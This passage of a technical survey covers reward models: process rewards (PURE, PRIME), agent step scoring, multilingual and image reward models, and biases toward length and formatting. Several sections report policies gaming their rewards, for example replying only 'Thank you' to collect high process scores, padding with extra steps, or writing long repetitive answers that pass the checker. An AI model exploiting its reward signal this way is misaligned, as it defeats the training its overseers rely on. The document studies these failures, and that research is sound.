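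For mathematics, the evidence supports using a strong process reward model with a small or medium-sized policy, but it is weaker for strong policies. Majority voting is the baseline for comparison in both cases, and it can also improve the choice of answer after a search. In one test with Skywork-PRM-7B, a vote among the finished solutions scored 86.8, while picking the solution with the highest minimum step score gave 83.0.

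### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards

DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, learned to reason mainly from verifiable rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, note that DeepSeek's report on the model lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, give three obstacles and say that DeepSeek had reached similar conclusions:

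- Steps are hard to define and judge. Even a wrong step can help if it rules out an approach.
- A policy learns to exploit a fixed reward model. Updating the reward model during training requires new step labels, and estimating those from continuations takes about ten times as many samples as generating whole responses.
- Training a separate process reward model beforehand adds further cost.

These objections are mostly about cost and robustness, and they leave open whether step scores contain useful information. To address them, Cheng and colleagues changed how step scores contribute to the reward, and Cui and colleagues removed the need for step labels.

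### Why adding up step scores can fail

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs to estimate how much each step contributed to the result. The usual estimate, called the return, adds up the rewards from that step to the end:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, and γ is a discount that can reduce the weight of later steps. With γ set to 1 and every step scoring 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5 and a ten-step one earns 9.0. The policy can therefore increase its total reward by adding unnecessary steps. If wrong steps score below zero, it can also get a higher total by stopping before difficult steps.

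Cheng and colleagues give an example from their own training. The policy spent three steps planning and six on a solution that went wrong at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Return, summed | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
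| Return, minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model scored the steps sensibly, but summing its scores gave the planning steps positive returns and every solution step a negative one. Training on such returns teaches the policy to plan without ever solving the problem.

Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score, every step up to $w$ gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero. Extra good steps then earn nothing. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that multiplies each score by a weight before adding them up:

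$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The lowest scores get the largest weights. As $T$ approaches zero, the sum approaches the minimum rule. PURE sets $T$ to 0.1. Existing training code needs no other change.

The team trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summation, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 to about 30. The minimum rule gave these averages:

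| Policy | Before training | Process reward only | Verifiable reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

In the last column, the training program had the correct answers to only a tenth of the problems. Process rewards alone did about as well as verifiable rewards, and the runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and some of the benchmarks are very small. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 points of the 5-point gain from combining the rewards come from nine extra correct answers on AMC23, which has 40 problems. The 3.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

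The minimum rule delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. At about step 270, the run that used only process rewards began to receive higher rewards while its answers got worse. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you", or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so it gave the harmless opening a high score that could not account for the missing solution. This happened in every run that relied only on process rewards. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

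Policies can exploit verifiable rewards too. When the team doubled the weight of the process rewards in a combined run, the policy began writing long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five steps.

### PRIME: step rewards from final answers

PRIME, the method from Cui and colleagues, needs no step labels. It uses an implicit reward, which *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had introduced. The reward for each token compares two language models, a trained one $\pi_\phi$ and a frozen reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

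$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The response's total score, $r_\phi(y)$, is the sum over its tokens. If $o$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,o\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y)\big) - (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)$$

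With PRIME's β of 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.6 under the trained model and 0.3 under the reference model gets a score of about +0.035. This score is the token's contribution to the prediction about the whole response. The token has no label for whether it belongs to a valid step. In the 2024 paper, adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further improvement.

PRIME updates the reward model along with the policy:

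1. The policy, reward model and reference all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model, so every token's reward is initially zero.
2. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks the final answers or runs unit tests.
3. The program drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
4. The reward model scores every token of the remaining responses, then trains on the same responses and their outcomes.
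5. The algorithm adds two advantages for each token, one from the process rewards and one from the outcome. It measures each against the policy's other responses to the same prompt.
6. PPO's clipped update changes the policy.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with the same algorithm using outcome rewards alone. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for outcome rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, but each step took about 28% longer by the paper's timings, so it was roughly twice as fast overall. In a run of 800 steps, PRIME still led by 3.7 points.

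The outcome-only baseline may have been weak, though. It averaged 42.4 on the five mathematics benchmarks, while Cheng and colleagues reached 48.3 from the same base model with verifiable rewards alone. They report 48.9 for PRIME's final model. The two projects used different data and training settings, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests a well-tuned outcome reward could close much of the gap.

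PRIME gives clearer evidence that a reward model benefits from learning from the policy it scores. The team tried a reward model trained in advance on 500,000 responses from Llama and Qwen models. When they kept it fixed, its accuracy started high and fell as the policy changed. The reward models that kept learning from the policy's new responses became more accurate. The best results came from the one that started as a copy of the policy, with no advance training.

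Summing rewards doesn't always cause a collapse, since PRIME sums its token rewards without one. This may be because PRIME constantly updates its reward model and checks the outcome of every problem. PURE's summation runs collapsed even with outcome checks on a tenth of the problems.

These results answer some of the objections, but only for policies of up to 7 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. They support using process rewards alongside verifiable ones, mainly to speed up learning, but not in place of them where a program can check the answer. PRIME depends on those checks, and PURE eventually failed without them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge process reward models by their effect on the policies they train, which step-level accuracy doesn't measure.

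### Step rewards for agents

Agents may take many actions before anyone can check the result. Yang and colleagues note that an agent often sees only part of its environment and that later outcomes depend on earlier decisions. A single reward at the end therefore gives little information about which action went wrong.

DataPRM, published in April 2026, scores agents that analyse data by writing code, running it and reading the output. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that existing process reward models missed these agents' silent errors, in which the code runs but the result is wrong. For example, one agent reported drawing a buffer zone on a map, but the saved image didn't show it. The models also penalised useful exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error message and correcting the name.

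DataPRM has 4 billion parameters and can run its own code to inspect the data before judging a step. It can also send questions about documents and images to other models. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct and 0 for one that it can't recover from. The team trained it on more than 7,000 examples, most of whose labels came from DeepSeek-V3.2. In 100 spot checks, people agreed with 86% of the labels.

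The team had Qwen3-235B write up to 16 solutions per task and tested how well each method chose among them. DABStep has 450 data analysis questions, and the team used 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench.

| Method, 16 solutions | Size of scorer | DABStep | ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 38.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-235B judging its own work | 235B | 39.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 72B | 29.1 | 20.5 |
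| GenPRM | 32B | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| ThinkPRM | 14B | 34.0 | 18.0 |
| DataPRM | 4B | 40.9 | 25.6 |

All the mathematics models did worse than a majority vote, so skill at checking written solutions didn't transfer to checking agents' work. DataPRM did better than the vote, but by only 13 questions on DABStep and two tasks on ScienceAgentBench, which could be chance. A version of DataPRM that reasoned in text without running code scored 38.9 on DABStep, so most of DataPRM's lead over the mathematics models doesn't depend on running code.

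For reinforcement learning, Qiu and colleagues gave equal weight to the final outcome and the average step score. They also replaced the last step's score with the outcome whenever the two disagreed. Suppose two attempts fail, with step scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 0. Both get an outcome reward of zero, so with outcome rewards alone GRPO treats them the same. The combined reward is 0.33 for the first and zero for the second. Averaging also removes the direct reward for extra steps, although a policy could still raise its average by adding easy ones.

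Using this reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two data analysis benchmarks. It beat the same model trained on outcomes alone, which stopped improving after about 200 training steps as its responses became less varied, while the combined run kept improving. This comparison supports step rewards for agents, but it covers only one policy and one kind of task, and both runs used known answers. Each DataPRM judgement takes about 21,500 tokens, three times as many as GenPRM.

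## Reward models for languages other than English and for images

Most open reward models were trained on English preference pairs, and the benchmarks used to rank them are also in English. Developers use these models to train chatbots that answer in Korean or Hindi, and many chatbots answer questions about pictures. English text benchmarks don't measure the abilities that either task requires.

### How much accuracy drops outside English

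*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translates RewardBench into 23 languages, apparently counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. The languages use eight scripts and include Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian and Ukrainian. Each language has the same 2,869 items, so a model's accuracy can be compared directly across languages. A smaller additional part tests whether a model can pick the better of two translations between English and either German or Chinese.

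Gureja and colleagues translated the benchmark with Google Translate, and people then checked the results. The team removed items with several translation errors and items that only make sense in English, such as a request for rhymes with "moon". Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also judged a sample of the translated pairs. They agreed with the original labels 80% to 87% of the time at first, and 94% to 98% after the team refined the data. The later judgments weren't fully independent, because the team discussed disagreements with the annotators, some of whom had preferred a helpful answer to a harmful request. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes the benchmark as professionally translated by people, which contradicts Gureja and colleagues' own account.

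Language models used as judges lost about 3 points on average compared with English, and none lost more than about 6. Scalar reward models and DPO-trained models lost more than 8 points on average and over 13 at worst. This comparison does not isolate the effect of model type, because the models also differed in size and base model. The judges included GPT-4 Turbo and 70-billion-parameter Llamas, while the scalar models had at most 13 billion parameters. The table shows two judges followed by three scalar models.

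| Model | Average | Portuguese | Chinese | Hindi | Persian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| URM, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 64.0 |
| BTRM, built on Qwen2 7B | 70.5 | 75.5 | 72.0 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 70.3 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 67.3 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 62.3 | 59.9 | 59.7 |

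Gureja and colleagues report that reward models do best in Portuguese and worst in Arabic. The average score of the 23 models in their full results is also highest in Portuguese, at 70.5, but it is lowest in Persian, at 64.1. They found that models do better in languages with more training data. However, models do worse in Persian and Hindi, which the paper classes as high-resource, than in Indonesian, which has less data but uses the Latin alphabet.

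The drop in accuracy also depends on the task. Among the ten best models, it was 6.2 points on ordinary chat and 2.3 on reasoning, where most items are programs that look much the same in any language. On chat, URM lost 20.8 points and GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6.

Some of the measured drop comes from the translations. When the team replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker open system, scores fell by another one to three points.

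### Why English preferences transfer

A reward model trained only on English preference pairs can still score Korean responses because its base model was trained on a lot of Korean text. The pairs train it to prefer, for example, correct answers to incorrect ones, and its earlier training helps it recognise correct answers in other languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), an early demonstration, used a reward model trained on one language to improve summaries and dialogue in another, through both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling.

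Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested whether training in the target language would work better. They took 86,000 English pairs, machine-translated them into four languages and trained a separate reward model on each version. They then tested the models on their own translations of RewardBench. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

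| Test language | Trained on translated pairs | Trained on English pairs | Advantage of English: chat | Advantage of English: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | +7.6 | +9.4 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | +0.2 | +12.9 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | −14.0 | +26.7 |

Reward models trained on English had the highest average score in every language, including in a repeat of the experiment with Qwen2.5 3B. But they did much worse on Chinese chat, where the English-trained Llama scored 54.7, not far above chance.

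Hong and colleagues suggest that English training wins because it disturbs the base model least. To test this, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and stacked the five hidden states into a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_5$, show how far the states spread in different directions. The measure is the largest value's share of the total:

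$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_3+\sigma_4+\sigma_5}$$

$f$ would be 1 if all five states were identical, and 0.2 if they were equally long and at right angles to one another. English training kept $f$ closest to its value in the base model. Korean training raised it most, which suggests that the Korean-trained model had lost distinctions it could make before.

This evidence is a correlation, and part of the result has a simpler explanation. The non-English training data was all machine-translated, so the experiment compares original text with translated text as well as English with other languages. Translation could easily have damaged programs and equations, which would fit the large gaps on reasoning tasks. The results therefore don't show that English pairs work better than pairs written and labelled by native speakers of other languages.

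English-trained reward models were useful for training in other languages. Hong and colleagues used them to rank a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers in each of four languages, then trained the model on the best and worst answers with DPO. The largest gain in its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.3 points, in Spanish. Labels from reward models trained in the target language tied in Chinese and did worse in the other three languages. A language model judged these comparisons, so any weakness it has in those languages affects the results.

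Released models transfer unevenly across languages too. On Hong and colleagues' translations, ArmoRM fell from 90.4 in English to 80.1 in Spanish and 69.6 in Chinese. GPT-4o scored 72.1 in Chinese on those translations but 79.8 on M-RewardBench, so scores on the same test can vary by several points depending on how it was translated or run. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model trained on English forum preferences was right 57% of the time on Korean translations of science questions, the same as its base model. On simple explanations in Chinese, it was right 68% of the time, against 51% for the base model.

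Developers can avoid some of the problem by translating a response into English before scoring it. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) considers this method, which also keeps the instruction in English so that the reward model scores text similar to its training data. Each response then needs an extra translation, and the reward model can't penalise awkward wording that the translation has removed.

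### Open multilingual reward models

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* has 8,063 samples in 13 languages other than English, based on prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. At least three annotators fluent in the language compared each pair of responses. NVIDIA instructed them to penalise answers in the wrong language, a fault that rarely comes up in English data. Chinese accounts for 30% of the samples and Indonesian for 2%, or about 170.

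NVIDIA's multilingual judge, Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, learned from this dataset. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, cover far more languages with a family of smaller judges. The mR3 models have 4 to 14 billion parameters and learned from 100,000 examples in 72 languages:

1. The team gathered more than 3 million examples from public datasets. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics for those that had none.
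2. GPT-OSS-120B judged each example three times: with English instructions and reasoning, with translated instructions and English reasoning, and entirely in the example's own language.
3. The team kept an example only if all three judgements were correct and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, couldn't solve it in all five attempts. This left 441,199 examples.
4. The team selected 100,000 of them, favouring harder ones, and trained Qwen3 models to imitate the judgements, starting with the easiest.

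The weights, data and code are public, so others can repeat the training. The table compares the largest mR3 model with other judges on M-RewardBench and two benchmarks that aren't translations of RewardBench. MM-Eval covers 18 languages, and IndoPref tests preferences in Indonesian. All the scores come from the mR3 team.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 89.2 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
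| Qwen3-14B, with only a prompt | 88.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with only a prompt | 89.1 | 85.0 | 72.2 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.0 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
| RM-R1 32B | 88.0 | 80.6 | 69.3 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 79.5 | 77.3 | 48.2 |

The top five models score within 1.2 points of one another on M-RewardBench. On MM-Eval, however, NVIDIA's judge trails mR3 by almost 10 points. M-Prometheus, an earlier multilingual judge, does no better than chance on IndoPref. The first column is therefore of little help in choosing a judge for Indonesian.

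Most of mR3's accuracy comes from its base model, since training added only 0.7 to 1.7 points to what Qwen3-14B achieved with a prompt. Training made a larger difference when the judge had to reason in the user's language, where native speakers rated the reasoning's factual accuracy at 2.78 out of 3 for mR3 and 2.06 for the untrained Qwen3. Reasoning in English still gave the most accurate verdicts.

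Anugraha and colleagues also used mR3 and NVIDIA's judge to label training data for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Before training, the policy won 39.1% of comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini across 23 languages. It won 45.2% after training on mR3's labels and 47.0% after training on NVIDIA's. mR3's labels worked better for mathematics and for a test of regional knowledge. On the regional test, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.8% with mR3's labels and to 66.1% with NVIDIA's.

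In 2026, smaller models were also scoring well on M-RewardBench. *CroCo* (2026) found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beat the benchmark's original baselines, so the weak results of the 2024 scalar models no longer represent all scalar reward models. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that its judge, DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B, is the best open-weight model on the benchmark. The judge was trained to be less sensitive to translationese, the stiff wording that marks a text as a translation. This matters because M-RewardBench consists almost entirely of machine translations.

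Accuracy within each language also can't show whether a model scores one language higher overall than another, because such a shift wouldn't change the rankings within either language. But a developer who kept all responses above a fixed score would keep too many in the favoured language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* tests for such shifts in four judges and four open reward models, two of them from Skywork. Its main finding is a bias in favour of languages with less data.

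### Adding images: Skywork-VL Reward

A vision-language model is a language model that can also read images. Developers turn one into a reward model much as they do a text model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which has three parts. A visual encoder divides the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers, a small adapter converts these lists into visual tokens, and the language model reads these tokens together with the prompt and response. The team replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head and trained the model with the ordinary pairwise loss.

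The training pairs came from four sources:

- LLaVA-Critic has 113,000 examples of answers about images, which GPT-4o scored or ranked.
- RLAIF-V has about 83,000 pairs, also about images.
- Version 0.2 of Skywork's own preference data supplied the text-only pairs.
- A private set of about 50,000 comparisons covers mathematics and science problems with images. People judged both the correctness and the reasoning of the answers.

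The team removed duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels from the public data, then trained a preliminary reward model on the remaining 200,000 pairs. If this model gave a chosen response a low score, or scored it close to the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen response. About 150,000 public pairs remained, and the final training set had roughly 190,000 pairs, 70% of them with images. Rewriting the unclear cases makes the pairs easier to learn from, but it could also teach the model to score GPT-4o's style higher.

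The first of two training stages used only pairs with images, and the second added the text-only pairs at a tenth of the learning rate. The visual encoder stayed frozen throughout to preserve what it had learned from far more images than the preference data contains. Training could therefore change how the model uses visual details but couldn't teach the encoder to detect new ones.

On the text-only RewardBench, the finished model scored 90.1, three points below Skywork's 8-billion-parameter text model. The team also used its model to build preference data for a vision-language policy, whose score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 69.2 to 73.5. With the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B in place of the reward model, the policy reached 71.2, so about half of the gain came from the specialised training. The team released the weights but not the in-house comparisons.

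### VL-RewardBench and judging without looking

VL-RewardBench has 1,250 items in three groups: general questions about images, visual hallucinations and reasoning. A hallucination here is a description of something that isn't in the image, such as a dog in a photo of an empty street. Such a description can be fluent and detailed, so a judge that reads only the text may well prefer it. These are the results that Wang and colleagues at Skywork report:

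| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Average of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.3 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 50.8 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 68.8 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 67.8 | 52.5 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 43.4 | 42.0 | 63.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
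| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 | 33.9 |

On hallucinations, the two smallest general models in the table score below the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random, and the older one picks the accurate answer only 19% of the time. Unless many of its verdicts were unusable, the older model must often have chosen the false description, as a judge would if it rewarded rich detail without checking the picture.

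Reward-model training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on hallucinations from 42.0 to 80.0. It showed no sign of improving reasoning, even though the training data included 50,000 reasoning comparisons. The trained model scored 61.0 on reasoning and the prompted base model scored 63.0, a difference within sampling error.

Two examples in the Skywork paper are also weak evidence that the model looks at images. In one, both answers correctly calculate the area of a sector of a circle, and the concise answer scores 5.86 while a rambling one scores −15.5. In the other, both answers name the right country from a bar chart, and the shorter one again scores much higher. A text model could have made the same choices without seeing either image. The hallucination score is much better evidence, and rerunning the test without the images would show how much of that score comes from clues in the text.

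*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) introduces IXC-2.5-Reward, which adds a scoring head to a different vision-language model and can also judge answers about video. Its training labels came partly from GPT-4o and partly from programs that check answers. It scores much higher than Skywork's model on general questions and much lower on hallucinations. Skywork's model has a clear lead overall because about 60% of the benchmark, judging from the published averages, tests for hallucinations. If the three groups of items count equally, the two models are 0.4 points apart. The IXC team also used its model as the reward in PPO and reports that the resulting chat model followed instructions about images better.

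R1-Reward writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer. *R1-Reward* (2025) describes several changes that make reinforcement learning stable enough to train it. GRPO-style normalisation can produce extreme advantages. For example, if 15 of 16 sampled judgements are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −3.9. The method therefore filters advantages before each update. It also adds a consistency reward, because the written analysis sometimes supported one answer while the verdict named the other. According to the paper, R1-Reward beats earlier models on several multimodal benchmarks, and a majority vote over repeated judgements improves it further.

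These benchmarks are in English, so they don't test whether a judge that checks images well in English also does so in other languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to translate VL-RewardBench into 25 languages. These are the 23 languages of M-RewardBench plus Bengali and Kazakh, which the researchers added because they considered none of the 23 low-resource.

### Step scores for problems with images

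VisualPRM, released in 2025, is a process reward model for solutions to problems with images. The updated version of its training data, VisualPRM400K-v1.1, has about 565,000 solutions with 3.17 million steps. Each step has a hard Monte Carlo label, which marks it correct if at least one of 16 continuations succeeds. Only 3.6% of steps have a negative label.

In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much training data these models need. They trained two vision-language models on different subsets of the data and tested them on VisualProcessBench, which has human-labelled steps. InternVL2.5-8B trained on a random quarter of the data scored within two points of its result with the full dataset.

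One reason is that most solutions contain little contrast. Only 7.7% have both correct and incorrect steps, and the rest mostly repeat that every step is fine. Li and colleagues therefore rank solutions by a measure that favours a mixture of labels. If $p$ is the share of steps labelled correct and $R$ is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps, the score is

$$\text{BIS} = \big(p(1-p) + 0.05\big)\,R$$

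BIS stands for balanced-information score, and $R$ is set to 1 if no step has a positive label. Here are three invented six-step solutions:

| Solution | Steps labelled correct | $p(1-p)$ | $R$ | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Solution A ranks highest because it has clear errors and trustworthy correct steps. B contains no errors to learn from. C has a good mix of correct and incorrect steps, but the steps labeled correct rarely lead to the right answer, so many of those labels are probably wrong.

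The table gives F1 scores on VisualProcessBench, over all its problems:

| Training data | InternVL2.5-8B, random | InternVL2.5-8B, by BIS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| All | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

With BIS, InternVL needs about 10% of the data to match its performance with the full dataset, and Qwen needs about 25%. The 10% subset can hold nearly all the mixed solutions, which helps explain why adding more data improves results so little. Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to show that a subset is better than the full dataset.

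BIS reduces the compute needed to train on the public dataset, but not the compute needed to label a new one. It uses the Monte Carlo labels, so someone must first run 16 continuations from every step of every solution, including the 90% that BIS then discards.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among 16 solutions from a vision-language policy. The model trained on all the data raised accuracy from 52.8% to 57.5% on MathVista and from 8.7% to 12.0% on the much harder OlympiadBench. The model trained on the best 25% of the data reached 59.0% and 12.7%. These results don't include a comparison with majority voting among the 16 answers, which is often a strong competitor to process reward models on text problems.

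## What open reward models are biased towards

A reward model's random errors largely cancel out over many responses, but a bias pushes scores the same way every time, and a policy trained on those scores can learn to exploit it.

### Length and formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used URM-LLaMa-3-8B to score three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

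RM-Bench tests for this bias by pairing right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the chat part, the short right answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones average 489. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 88.9% on the easy comparisons, where the right answer is more detailed or more formatted than the wrong one, and 42.1% on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is.

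A rough calculation separates the two influences. Suppose correctness adds an amount $q$ to the log-odds of choosing the right answer, and style adds $s$ when it favours that answer and subtracts $s$ when it doesn't. If $a$ is the accuracy in each condition, then

$$\ln\frac{a_{\text{easy}}}{1-a_{\text{easy}}} = q+s, \qquad \ln\frac{a_{\text{hard}}}{1-a_{\text{hard}}} = q-s$$

When accuracy on the hard comparisons is below 50%, $q-s$ is negative, which means style outweighs correctness. For the Gemma model, $q$ is 0.88 and $s$ is 1.20. With no difference in style, the formula predicts an accuracy of 70.7%, close to the model's actual 71.9% on the normal comparisons.

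| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness, $q$ | Style, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM, built on Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
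| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 2.67 | 0.81 |

The first six models are about equally accurate on the normal comparisons but differ greatly in how much they reward style, and SOLAR gives plainer answers higher rewards. The accuracies for the two Skywork models come from *Patterning in Practice* and the others from the RM-Bench paper. Scores can vary between sources. The RM-Bench paper reports an accuracy of 50.7 for InternLM2-20B on the hard comparisons, while *Patterning in Practice* reports 62.8.

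Style bias lowers accuracy most where errors are hard to spot. Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.4% on the hard mathematics comparisons and 30.7% on the hard coding ones. Separate outputs for correctness and verbosity don't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues plotted these two outputs of Nemotron-340B-Reward, the correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety part. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

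### Length penalties, OffsetBias and curated data

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each word. In the Schrödinger example, a penalty of 0.026 per word would be just enough to put the correct sentence ahead of the longer wrong one. But the same penalty would take more than five points from a correct answer that needed 200 extra words, and it would not correct the bias towards Markdown. ArmoRM's correction for predicted verbosity is more refined, but it also applies one rule to every prompt.

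No penalty can make a reward model better at detecting mistakes. Even if a perfect penalty reduced $s$ to zero for the Gemma model, the model would still get only about 72% of comparisons right in all three conditions.

OffsetBias addresses the problem with training pairs whose rejected responses look good but contain errors. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B scores 6.9 points higher than FsfairX on the hard comparisons and 1.9 points lower on the easy ones. Both are Llama 3 models of the same size, but comparing them isn't a controlled test of the training data. The improvement doesn't carry over to reward modelling in general. In tests by Liu and colleagues at Skywork, the OffsetBias model averaged 67.1 over seven benchmarks, about the same as ArmoRM and InternLM2-20B, and had the lowest RMB score of the eight earlier open reward models in their main comparison.

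Models trained on curated data have the strongest results. Between Skywork's Gemma model and its second-generation Llama model, $q$ tripled while $s$ fell by only a third. Style still affects the newer model about as strongly as it affects the OffsetBias model, but the newer model is so much better at recognising correct answers that style rarely decides the outcome. The base model changed along with the data, so curation may not explain the whole gain. Outsiders also cannot rule out overlap between Skywork's training data and RM-Bench, because the training data is private.

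### Rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to RewardBench items. Each was meant to preserve the meaning, or at least leave the better response better. Some imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, and others are deliberately adversarial. The table gives accuracy before and after six of them for three scalar models and Skywork-Critic-70B, a generative judge:

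| Change | Skywork Llama 8B v0.2 | InternLM2-20B | URM Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and responses paraphrased | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 85 → 73 | 92 → 82 |
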